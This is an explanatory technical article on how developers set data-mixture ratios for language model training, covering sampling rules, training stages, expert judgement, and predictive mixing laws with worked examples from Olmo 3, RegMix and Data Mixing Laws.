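# Data mixture design for training and aligning language models

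## What a data mixture is and at which stages ratios are set

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which a language model's training data come from different sources. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers collect its training text from web pages, computer code, academic papers, encyclopedias and other sources, some of which supply thousands of times more text than others. Training runs are limited in length, so using more text from one source leaves less room for the rest. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for setting the proportions, reports that the choice significantly affects how well the model performs.

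Developers assign these shares to domains. A domain is a group of training data, broad or narrow, that they treat as one unit when they set ratios. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of mixing methods led from the Allen Institute for AI, distinguishes sources, whose documents have a common origin, from topics, which divide a single source by subject. For example, code from GitHub is a source, and web pages about politics are a topic.

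### The problem in formal terms

Take m domains and give each a mixture weight, p₁ to pₘ. No weight is negative and together they sum to one. If Dᵢ is the distribution of texts within domain i, the model trains on a weighted sum of the domain distributions:

P = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₘDₘ

Sampling from P means picking domain i with probability pᵢ and then picking a text from that domain. In a run of one trillion tokens, a weight of 0.4 for code means about 400 billion tokens of code.

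Finding the best weights involves two optimisations, one inside the other. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, state them in roughly this form, where θ stands for the model's parameters and Lᵢ for its average prediction error (its loss) on domain i:

Inner problem: θ(p) = the θ that minimises p₁L₁(θ) + … + pₘLₘ(θ)

Outer problem: choose the p that minimises E(θ(p))

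The inner problem is ordinary training on a given mixture. The outer problem is to find the mixture that produces the best model, as judged by some measure of error E. Nobody can solve this directly at full scale, because each candidate p requires a complete training run. Training also stops when the compute runs out, not when the loss reaches its minimum, so the best mixture weights can depend on model size and run length. Practical methods therefore replace one or both problems with something that takes less compute, such as a formula that predicts performance from small runs.

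Researchers must also choose E, and a different E can give a different best mixture. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses loss on held-out text. The *Olmix* study averages bits per byte (BPB) over a suite of tasks. BPB measures how badly a model predicts a reference answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that when they shifted the task suite towards question answering, mathematics or code, their procedure returned mixtures that favoured that ability.

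The formulation above has one p for the whole run, which is static mixing. In dynamic mixing the weights change as training proceeds.

A developer who weights domains decides how much of the training run goes to each one, such as code or web pages, but not which documents to use. Choosing the documents is a separate step, in which the developer scores each one, perhaps with a classifier for text quality, and keeps or drops it based on the score. Most projects do both. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 bands of quality, 480 subsets in all. They set each topic's share using mixing experiments, then repeated the better documents within each topic more often, up to seven times. The two operations become more alike as domains get smaller, and if every document were its own domain, giving one a weight of zero would be the same as dropping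 it.

### Four simple rules

Several rules produce weights without test runs. They use only the amount of data in each domain, Nᵢ, and in one case the length of the run, R, measured in the same unit.

The natural distribution, or proportional sampling, gives each domain its share of the available data:

pᵢ = Nᵢ / (N₁ + … + Nₘ)

The uniform mixture gives every domain the same weight:

pᵢ = 1/m

Temperature sampling covers the ground between them. Write qᵢ for a domain's natural share. Then, for a temperature T that the developer picks,

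pᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / (q₁^(1/T) + … + qₘ^(1/T))

At T = 1 this is the natural distribution. As T rises, the weights approach uniform, and as T falls towards zero, the largest domain's weight approaches 1. The rule is common in multilingual models, where each language is a domain. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists temperatures of 1.43 for mBERT and 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. The temperature for mmBERT, a more recent model, rose from 1.43 to 2.00 and then to 3.33 during training. Some papers write α for 1/T, so raising α has the opposite effect to raising T.

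All three rules ignore how often a small domain has to repeat. The repetition factor measures this:

repetition factor = pᵢ × R / Nᵢ

A domain's repetition factor is the number of tokens a run takes from the domain, divided by the number the domain contains. At a factor of 0.5, half the data go unused, and at a factor of 8, the run passes over the same data eight times. Heavy repetition can waste compute and lead the model to memorise. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) examined mC4, a web corpus in which English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba, the smallest language. With a sampling temperature of T = 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, data in the smallest languages were repeated more than 100 times.

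UniMax, the rule they proposed instead, spreads the budget as evenly as it can while capping the number of passes over each domain. It works from the smallest domain to the largest, at each step dividing the remaining budget equally among the domains that don't yet have an allocation. The current domain gets that equal share, or the capped amount if the share would exceed the cap. Chung and colleagues measure the budget in characters because counting tokens would require a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) before they had decided which languages to train it on.

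### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 2,500 billion tokens of web pages, 400 billion of code and 100 billion of academic papers, and plans a run of 2,400 billion tokens. The natural shares are 25/30, 4/30 and 1/30. At T = 2 the rule takes the square root of each share. These roots are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 1, so the weights are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8.

For UniMax with a cap of four passes, the developer starts with the papers. An equal split would give them 800 billion tokens, but the cap limits them to 400 billion. The developer then splits the remaining 2,000 billion equally between code and web pages, giving each 1,000 billion. Code stays within the cap, since four passes over it would allow 1,600 billion.

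| Rule | Web pages: weight (repetition factor) | Code: weight (repetition factor) | Papers: weight (repetition factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 83.3% (0.8) | 13.3% (0.8) | 3.3% (0.8) |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 62.5% (0.6) | 25.0% (1.5) | 12.5% (3) |
| Temperature, T = 3.33 | 51.1% (0.49) | 29.5% (1.8) | 19.4% (4.7) |
| Uniform mixture | 33.3% (0.32) | 33.3% (2) | 33.3% (8) |
| UniMax, cap of 4 | 41.7% (0.4) | 41.7% (2.5) | 16.7% (4) |

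The natural distribution makes 0.8 passes over every domain. No other mixture has a lower maximum number of passes, because giving one domain fewer passes means giving another more. The uniform mixture discards two thirds of the web pages and makes eight passes over the papers. Temperature doesn't control repetition directly, so the developer has to calculate that the papers get fewer than four passes at T = 2 and more than four at T = 3.33. UniMax does control repetition directly, but it gives the tokens it withholds from the papers to other domains, and code repeats more than under the uniform mixture.

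The same arithmetic shows when a mixture that looks reasonable in percentages would repeat some data many times. *Olmix*, by Chen and colleagues, gives the example of a mixture with 40% code when code makes up 5% of the available data. If the training run uses as many tokens as the whole pool contains, it passes over the code eight times.

### The stages of training

Developers train a modern model in several stages and set the data ratios again at each one. The unit they count changes from tokens to examples, then to preference pairs and finally to tasks. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage.

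Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The model learns to predict ordinary text, and the mixture sets the share of training tokens that comes from each source. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues drew 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of 9.31 trillion. Web pages made up 87% of the pool and 76% of the mixture. Code rose from 1.5% to 6.9%, as they used its 137 billion tokens about 3 times on average to get 409 billion. They used mathematical web pages about 4.5 times. Some projects split pretraining into stages with different mixtures. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), which describes the mixing method DeMix, uses three stages of about 14, 6 and 2 trillion tokens and raises the share of high-quality mathematics and code at each step.

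Midtraining is a short, late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, during this stage (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, 2026). Shares of the mixture are still measured in tokens, but a small dataset can now make up a substantial share. Olmo 3's midtraining run used 100 billion tokens, of which 10.7 billion (10.7%) came from one collection of synthetic mathematics. A single pass over that collection would have made up less than 0.2% of the pretraining mixture. The full midtraining mixture was about 28% web pages, 20% code and 19% mathematics, and the rest was question-and-answer data, academic documents, instructions and worked reasoning. The smaller Olmo 3 model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, although the falling learning rate may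 account for part of the gain.

The mixture can also change during midtraining. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, describes midtraining on about 600 billion tokens in three phases, with longer documents in each phase. Data on tool use and other agent tasks grew from 1.5% to 3.3% of the mixture, and replayed pretraining data shrank from 13% to 9%. Olmo 3 had a separate phase for long documents. In early tests, a mixture with 66% long documents lowered the model's score on a set of general tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mixture with 34%.

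Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model on example prompts with answers, and developers usually measure the mixture in examples rather than tokens. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 models that reason step by step trained on about 2.27 million examples, a third of them from a single collection of mathematics problems. A dataset's share of examples can differ considerably from its share of tokens, since a long mathematical derivation contains far more text than a short chat reply. SFT data can also repeat a prompt with different answers, and Ettinger and colleagues kept up to 16 such copies of some prompts.

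### Preference pairs

The next stage is preference training, which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response is better. The label may come from a person, from another model, or from the way the developers built the pair. Olmo 3's reasoning models used 200,000 pairs. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The sources being mixed were therefore sources of prompts, which included about 41,000 from real chat logs and 19,000 from science questions.

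The usual mathematics for such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the chance, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

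A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Training adjusts it to minimise, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

With natural logarithms, the loss for one pair is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The reward model changes a lot in response to pairs it ranks wrongly and very little in response to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. When a developer pools several preference datasets, the total loss is a weighted sum of the losses on each dataset, as in pretraining, except that two datasets can label the same pair in opposite ways.

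Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies this loss to the same pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces r(x, y) with β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀ is that probability before this stage, and β is a constant. Minimising the loss therefore makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Reinforcement learning

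In reinforcement learning, developers supply tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and the model writes its own answers during training. Olmo 3's reasoning models were trained on about 105,000 prompts at this stage, with roughly 30,000 each for mathematics and for following precise instructions, 23,000 for code and 21,000 for general chat. Each domain had its own scoring method. A program compared mathematical answers with a reference, test cases checked the code, and another language model graded the chat.

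At this stage, a domain whose tasks are too easy or too hard for the model contributes less to training than its share of prompts suggests. The algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and gets no signal if they all earn the same reward, so Ettinger and colleagues dropped those groups of answers from each batch. For the smaller model, they had also removed prompts that it already solved more than five times out of eight.

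Most methods for finding ratios automatically are designed for the early stages of training. Of the sixteen methods named in the overview by Liu and colleagues, ten were built for pretraining, three for continued pretraining (further training of an existing model on new text), and three for SFT. None was built for preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues found that experiments on their reinforcement learning mixture took too long and cost too much to explore the options fully. They ran the datasets separately, kept the most promising, and used roughly equal amounts of data from the four domains, with slightly more for mathematics and instruction following.

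## The case for setting ratios by expert judgement

Developers often set mixture weights by hand. They choose starting values from experience, train test models and adjust the values based on the results. The argument for this is that an algorithm can find the weights that give the best score, but someone has to define the score, and it leaves out things developers know, such as what the model is for, which datasets they can trust, and which abilities they want that no benchmark (a standard test with known answers) measures.

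An experiment from Olmo 3's midtraining shows why the purpose of the model matters. Ettinger and colleagues trained on two lopsided mixtures of 100 billion tokens. One had extra web pages, question-and-answer data and instructions, but no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The other had extra mathematics, code and reasoning, but no question-and-answer data or instructions.

| Ability tested | Question-answering mixture | Mathematics and code mixture | Final mixture |
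|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Questions with written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |

The plain average of the six scores is 56.2 for the final mixture and 55.4 for the mathematics and code mixture, so a method that maximises the average would choose the final one. If the three mathematics and code scores count twice, the order reverses, with 50.8 for the final mixture and 51.8 for the other. The developer has to choose the weights, because test runs can't determine how much programmers matter compared with people who ask general questions.

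A dataset can also raise a benchmark score for the wrong reason, such as containing the benchmark's own questions. Ettinger and colleagues found benchmark questions in their candidate data, including complete validation and test sets. Many were in existing collections such as Flan, which consists of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. An algorithm that maximises benchmark scores would tend to give leaked data more weight, so someone has to check for leaks before running it.

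A useful dataset can also look harmful. When the team tested chat examples that used special markers for conversation turns, the score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model was putting the markers into its answers, and the score fell mostly because the grading program could not extract those answers. Replacing the markers with ordinary text brought the score to 46.02. An algorithm using only the scores would have cut the dataset's weight to zero, whereas the team found the cause and changed the format.

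Scores don't reflect licence restrictions either. SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematical web pages, did well in Olmo 3's tests, but it came with licence restrictions because its makers had used Llama models to write it. Ettinger and colleagues therefore made their own version with a different model.

The claim about abilities that no benchmark measures is harder to check. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that the pretraining mixture can affect later alignment and safety training, because it determines which styles and kinds of interaction the model is trained on first. Narrow or biased sources may make that later training harder. Experts can allow for such effects when they choose ratios, but if nothing measures an ability, there is no evidence that they chose well.

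### Drawing the domains

Before anyone can choose ratios, they have to decide what the ratios are between. Meta divided the data for its first LLaMA model, released in 2023, by origin. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), a study that estimates training mixtures from tokenisers, gives the reported shares:

- 67% Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- 15% C4, a filtered set of web pages
- 4.5% each for GitHub, Wikipedia and books
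- 2.5% arXiv papers
- 2% Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites

A year later, Meta described Llama 3's data by content. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives the mixture as about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, out of roughly 15 trillion tokens. Ratios like these are easier to connect to what the model should be able to do. They take more work to apply because a web page's address doesn't show what kind of knowledge the page contains, so Meta used a classifier to sort the pages.

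WebOrganizer, a tool that Alexander Wettig and colleagues published in 2025, has classifiers that label web pages by topic or format. Ettinger and colleagues used only its 24 topics to sort the web data for Olmo 3. The original classifier was too slow for trillions of tokens, so they trained a simpler one to imitate it. They also sorted academic PDFs into the same 24 topics and divided code by programming language.

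These boundaries keep changing during model development. David Heineman, who works on Olmo, lists several changes in his lecture *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (2026). The team replaced one collection of mathematical web pages with another, exchanged its code dataset for a more educational one, and split academic papers by field of study. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues classify such changes as adding, removing, splitting or revising a domain. They see the same pattern in SmolLM, Hugging Face's series of small open models.

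### Starting weights and tests of single datasets

A common starting point is the natural distribution with a few corrections. According to *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025), the developers of OLMo 1.7, an ancestor of Olmo 3, kept nearly proportional weights but doubled Wikipedia's and halved Common Crawl's.

Developers then run ablations, training runs that change one ingredient to measure its effect. Heineman advises reading the data first. Spam and text that isn't language are easy to spot and remove. Developers can switch from intuition to experiments once obvious problems are rare and the question is whether a readable document helps with a particular task.

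For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues used a small experiment that they call a microanneal. The usual version has four steps:

1. Take 5 billion tokens from the dataset under test.
2. Add 5 billion tokens of web pages.
3. Continue training a partly trained model on the 10 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate.
4. Compare the result with a model that had the same treatment on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone.

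The last step separates the effect of the dataset from the effects of extra training and the falling learning rate. Separate groups could run these tests at the same time, each looking for data to improve one ability. For mathematics alone, they considered 25 sources in 80 runs and kept five.

The table shows some of the datasets they kept. The mixture has 100 billion tokens, so each billion is about 1%. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and HumanEval tests short programs.

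| Dataset | Tokens available (billions) | Tokens used (billions) | Gain in a single-dataset test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino mathematics, reused from OLMo 2 | 10.7 | 10.7 | MATH 10.4, GSM8K 38.2 |
| CraneMath, rewritten mathematical web pages | 5.6 | 5.6 | MATH 18.5, GSM8K 27.4 |
| TinyMATH, new problems modelled on MATH | 1.1 | 1.1 | MATH 13.2, GSM8K 13.9 |
| MegaMatt, rewritten mathematical web pages | 3.9 | 1.7 | MATH 8.0, GSM8K 13.0 |
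| CraneCode, rewritten Python programs | 18.8 | 10.0 | HumanEval 5.0 |
| Reddit threads turned into quiz questions | 21.6 | 5.9 | MMLU 3 |
| Nemotron questions and answers | 487 | 5.0 | Written answers 1.5 |

The gains for mathematics and code are relative to the model before the test, while the gains in the last two rows are relative to the run on web pages alone. The mathematics and code gains therefore include whatever the extra training would have added anyway, so a 10-point gain in mathematics is not directly comparable with a 3-point gain on MMLU.

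The test results clearly influenced the shares. The team used all the data from the three mathematics datasets with the largest gains on MATH, and less than half of MegaMatt, which had the smallest gain. However, the procedure has no formula for converting gains into shares. Two datasets each make up 10.0% of the mixture and four each make up 5.0%, and these round figures suggest that people picked them.

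The tests also show that experts don't always look beyond benchmarks. To make TinyMATH, the team generated 100 new problems for each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with the stated aim of improving performance on MATH. The experts could judge which datasets were sound, but they still directed their work towards a benchmark.

### Combining the datasets

A dataset that helps in a microanneal may duplicate or interfere with another. Ettinger and colleagues therefore ran integration tests, midtraining runs on complete candidate mixtures of 100 billion tokens. They added promising new datasets, kept the strong ones from earlier rounds, and then briefly trained each resulting model with SFT to see whether the gains lasted.

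Over five main rounds, the average score rose from 49.7 in the first to 50.7 in the third and 53.1 in the fifth. The average after SFT rose from 35.2 to 35.3 and then 37.3 in the same rounds. However, the score for filling gaps in code fell from 31.9 in the third round to 29.4 in the fifth. The fifth round was the first with leaked benchmark questions removed, so the true improvement may be larger than the rise in these averages.

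Integration tests can reveal effects that single-dataset tests miss. Datasets of worked reasoning improved mathematics and code in microanneals but slightly lowered some question-answering scores. When the team removed all the reasoning and instruction data from a complete mixture without changing its length, every group of scores fell, and the average dropped from 50.7 to 48.8.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, describes a similar process for SFT data. The developers trained Llama 3.1 on their previous mixture, Tülu 2, and looked for skills where it trailed the best models. For each weak skill, they gathered public datasets, created synthetic ones, and built the best mixture they could for that skill, ignoring all other scores. Models trained on these specialised mixtures gave them a rough upper limit for each skill. They then combined the mixtures and kept adding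 and removing datasets to improve the skills that still lagged. They also cut down very large datasets and removed benchmark questions. The new mixture was substantially better than Tülu 2's for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

When combining datasets, it helps to know the upper limit for each skill, which is the score a specialised model reaches on it. If a skill scores 72 in the specialised model and 70 in the combined one, more data for it can add little. If it scores only 50 in the combined model, the other data may be interfering with it, or its share of the mixture may be too small.

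Expert judgement and measurement are hard to separate in any of these recipes. Meta says it chose Llama 3's mixture with the help of experiments and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. The published ratios are not accompanied by a comparison with the alternatives. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model scored 91.6 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a good result for a model with 8% multilingual data, but it doesn't show that 8% was better than 5% or 15%.

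### Judgement inside automated methods

Automated methods also depend on several decisions that people make. The best evidence is in *Olmix*, where Chen and colleagues tested some of these decisions for a method that trains many proxy models and uses their results to predict the best mixture.

How the data is divided into domains affects how the search should work. With 24 web topics, the method found better mixtures when some proxy models were trained on only some of the topics. With seven sources, such as code, Wikipedia and academic PDFs, it did better when every proxy model was trained on all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because people had already selected the sources as useful, while the web topics included some with little value, such as adult content.

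How people divide the task suite determines how much each ability counts. *Olmix* uses 52 tasks and counts each programming language and MMLU subset as a separate task. Splitting one benchmark into ten tasks gives it ten times the influence, even if nobody intended that. Measuring general prediction instead of task performance would still require deciding how much each kind of text counts. Heineman compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on Olmo 2's data and the other on Olmo 3's. The second was worse at predicting C4 but better at predicting mathematical text and code.

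People also set the limit on how many times data can be repeated. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues tried maximum repetition factors from 2 upwards. As they raised the limit, the method steadily gave more weight to web pages about software development and less to literature, which had apparently been making up for the limited supply of software pages. The Olmo 3 team also fixed some ratios directly. They held web pages at 75% and code at 25%, and let the algorithm choose only the shares of programming languages within the code. For midtraining, they kept the natural distribution of topics because it was simpler and the ratios that the algorithm had found for pretraining were no better.

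The starting point can matter as well. A swarm's random mixtures scatter around a central mixture, called the prior, which developers could set to their own best guess. Chen and colleagues compared three priors by training 1-billion-parameter models on the mixtures that each led to. The average task BPB (lower is better) was 0.765 with the natural distribution, 0.763 with a strong prior and 0.797 with a weak prior, so the weak prior hurt much more than the strong one helped, relative to the natural distribution.

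This is weaker support for expert judgement than it appears, because no expert chose either of the artificial priors. Chen and colleagues got the strong prior by running the method once from the natural distribution and taking the mixture it proposed. They got the weak prior by using the same swarm to look for a mixture with the worst possible BPB. The test therefore shows what happens when the search starts near a mixture known to be good or bad. An expert's guess could fall anywhere between the two. When developers are unsure, Chen and colleagues recommend the natural distribution.

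### Replacing the expert with a language model

Part of an expert's work is reading samples of a dataset and judging what they would be good for. Held and colleagues hand this part to a language model. Their method, Model Estimated Data Utility (MEDU), works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of example questions from a benchmark. For each batch it describes the benchmark, the skills and knowledge needed, and the kinds of document likely to contain them.
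2. The model merges these descriptions in pairs until one remains.
3. Using that description, it reads 256 documents chosen at random from each dataset and rates each one as great, good, okay, poor or useless for the benchmark.
4. The ratings become numbers (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0), which give an estimate of the dataset's usefulness.

The alternative they tested is to train a proxy model on each dataset separately and measure how well it performs. One such run takes about 200 times as much computation as rating 256 documents with Llama 3 70B, the model they used.

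Knowing each dataset's usefulness isn't enough to set the ratios, because putting everything into the most useful dataset would leave the model with little variety and repeat that dataset many times. UtiliMax, the second method that Held and colleagues propose, adapts the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. In that theory, an investor balances expected return against risk, and spreading money across assets usually lowers the risk. UtiliMax treats datasets as the assets and errors in the usefulness estimates as the risk.

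Let uᵢⱼ be the usefulness of dataset i for task j, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected usefulness of a mixture for that task is

Uⱼ = p₁u₁ⱼ + … + pₘuₘⱼ

UtiliMax chooses the weights that minimise

√[(U₁ − 1)² + (U₂ − 1)² + …] + m(p₁² + … + pₘ²)

subject to a cap on each dataset's repetition factor. The first term is the mixture's distance from perfect usefulness on every task. The second is smallest when all the weights are equal, so it penalises concentration. Without the first term, the method reduces to UniMax.

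Suppose two datasets have estimated usefulness of 0.9 and 0.5 on a single task. Maximising usefulness alone would give the first dataset a weight of 1. UtiliMax gives it 0.55 and the other 0.45, if the cap allows. These weights are close to an even split, which limits the harm from bad estimates but also the benefit from good ones.

Held and colleagues compared 15 ways of setting ratios, with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters, and ranked them on each task. They tested one setting with plentiful data and one where data were so scarce that they had to be repeated. At the largest scale, UtiliMax with MEDU's ratings had the best average rank in both settings, at 3.4 and 2.9. Using the same ratings without the penalty on concentration gave 11.2 and 4.4. UniMax, which uses no estimates of usefulness, was close behind UtiliMax at 3.8 and 3.7. When ranks were averaged over all model sizes, UniMax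 was ahead in the setting with plentiful data.

The evidence that the language model's ratings are accurate is mixed. The ratings correlated significantly with the results of training on single datasets for only two of the five tasks checked. They predicted the performance of whole mixtures better, with a positive and significant correlation in all 30 comparisons. UtiliMax also assumes that a dataset's usefulness grows in proportion to its weight and doesn't depend on what else is in the mixture. But datasets can affect one another, which is why Ettinger and colleagues ran integration tests.

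MEDU can process far more documents than an expert could read, but it rates them against benchmarks that people have chosen. It can't identify data for an ability those benchmarks leave out, or determine how much that ability should matter.

### Cost, reproducibility and the limits of human categories

The usual objection to manual mixing is its cost. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call repeated trial and error prohibitively expensive at large scale. Small tests use less compute, but they still add up. At the standard length of 10 billion tokens, Olmo 3's 80 mathematics tests would total 800 billion tokens, eight times the length of the final midtraining run. Small tests also cover few of the possible combinations. The 24 datasets in the midtraining mixture form 276 pairs, and each pair could have many different ratios, so people have to guess which combinations are worth testing.

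This objection is strongest for pretraining, which has the longest full runs. Midtraining and SFT runs are short enough for a team to test complete mixtures several times, and the most detailed manual procedures come from these stages.

Manual mixtures are also difficult to reproduce. Held and colleagues note that OLMo 1.7's developers published their mixture weights but no method for the adjustments, which probably came from intuition and test results. Another team could copy the weights but would not know how to change them for a different collection of data. This hand-made mixture also ranked behind UniMax in both settings of Held and colleagues' comparison. That result is evidence against this set of adjustments rather than expert judgement in general, because the adjustments were modest and the experts had not chosen them for the tasks in the comparison.

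Published ratios can also be hard to verify from outside. *Data Mixture Inference* estimated the make-up of LLaMA's data from its tokeniser and got a very different distribution from the reported one. This doesn't prove the report wrong, because developers can train a tokeniser on a different mixture from the model. The Olmo 3 team avoids this problem by publishing the data itself, along with many of the test results. Other researchers can check what the team did, although they might make different choices from the same results.

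A more basic objection is that people group text by subject or origin, and training may not respond to those differences. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask whether the domains people define match the differences that matter to a model. They use gradients, the changes to a model's parameters that reduce its error on a piece of text. If two topics have nearly the same gradients, shifting weight between them will make little difference, however distinct they look to a reader. A single topic may also contain texts with very different gradients, which all get the same weight.

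An automated method that uses human categories has the same weakness, since it can adjust the weights of 24 topics but can't find a better way to divide the data. Xu and colleagues propose DoGraph, which sets weights by solving an optimisation problem on a graph, and report competitive results. They tested it on versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design that is small by current standards, so it remains unclear how much human categories harm a large model's performance.

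## The case for predicting the best mixture from small training runs

If developers could predict how well a mixture will work, they would not need to guess. Supporters of prediction argue that a model's error changes smoothly with the mixture weights, in a way that a simple function can describe. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, point out that every weight lies between 0 and 1, so predicting the error of an untested mixture mostly requires interpolating between tested ones. A modest number of small training runs may be enough to learn the function, which developers can then use to compare mixtures without further training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, report that scoring a million mixtures takes less than 10 seconds of processor time.

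Supporters also argue that people are bad at judging mixtures, because domains affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear model to the results of their small runs, adding text from PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, seemed to reduce the error on every other domain, which few experts would have guessed.

### Three steps

Most of these methods follow a procedure that Chen and colleagues set out in *Olmix*:

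1. Train a swarm of small proxy models, each on a different mixture, and measure how well each one performs.
2. Fit a mixing law, a function that takes the mixture weights and returns the predicted error.
3. Solve for the weights with the lowest predicted error, and train the full-size model on them.

The small runs can take very little compute. For RegMix, Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxy models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. Together, these runs took about 2% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can all happen at the same time.

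The procedure also needs a way to apply results from small models to large ones. Liu and colleagues assume rank invariance, meaning the order of mixtures from best to worst stays the same at every model size and run length, even though the errors change. Ye and colleagues think the order can change, so they project the results of their small runs to the size of the final model before comparing mixtures.

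### An exponential formula

Ye and colleagues started with two domains, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures that ranged from 25% to 75% code. The loss on each domain followed a constant plus an exponential function of that domain's share of the mixture.

They then added books as a third domain and trained models on 32 mixtures. They fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of the mixtures and tested them on the other eight. Two formulas were accurate, and they chose the one with fewer coefficients:

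Lᵢ(p) = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + … + tᵢₘpₘ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on domain i, and cᵢ is the part of it that no mixture can remove. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means that the training lowers the loss. Researchers call this law log-linear because the logarithm of Lᵢ − cᵢ is a linear function of the mixture weights.

On the eight test mixtures, the formula's average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105. In another experiment with five broad domains, most domains had little effect on one another. However, training on dialogue helped with internet text, and training on code and mathematics made the model worse at prose.

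### A worked example with web pages and code

Suppose a developer has two domains, web pages and code, and cares equally about writing code and answering questions. Let x be the share of code, so the share of web pages is 1 − x. The developer trains a few proxy models and fits these two laws:

code error = 0.6 + exp(−0.2 − 1.4x)

question-answering error = 0.7 + exp(−1.2 + 0.9x)

More code reduces the first error and increases the second.

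| Share of code | Code error | Question-answering error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.419 | 1.001 | 1.210 |
| 25% | 1.177 | 1.077 | 1.127 |
| 50% | 1.007 | 1.172 | 1.089 |
| 63% | 0.939 | 1.231 | 1.085 |
| 75% | 0.887 | 1.292 | 1.089 |
| 100% | 0.802 | 1.441 | 1.121 |

The average is lowest where a little more code would reduce one error exactly as fast as it increases the other:

1.4 × exp(−0.2 − 1.4x) = 0.9 × exp(−1.2 + 0.9x)

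Taking logarithms of both sides gives 2.3x = 1 + ln(1.4/0.9) = 1.442, so x is about 0.63. The curve is flat near this point, so any share of code between 50% and 75% gives an average within 0.005 of the best one.

### From small models to the final one

The formula applies to one model size and one run length. To reach a larger scale, Ye and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they extended the loss curves to a longer run and then to a larger model to estimate the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. They then fitted the mixing law to these estimates.

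"Data Mixing Laws" used its formula for predicting loss to choose a mixture of the domains in RedPajama, an open dataset modelled on the first LLaMA's training data. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture needed 73% as many steps to match the final loss of a model trained on RedPajama's default mixture.

The same kind of law can predict how much new data can be added when an existing model is trained further. Ye and colleagues continued training a small model on four mixtures of its original data and Python code. They used these runs to predict the share of Python at which the model would get no worse on the original data, and a further run confirmed the prediction.

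### Decision trees

RegMix uses boosted decision trees instead of assuming a formula. The trees sort mixtures with yes-or-no questions, such as whether code makes up more than 10%, and predict an error for each group. Each new tree corrects the mistakes of the trees before it. Trees can capture thresholds and complicated interactions, but they need more runs than a formula because they have to learn the shape of the relationship from data.

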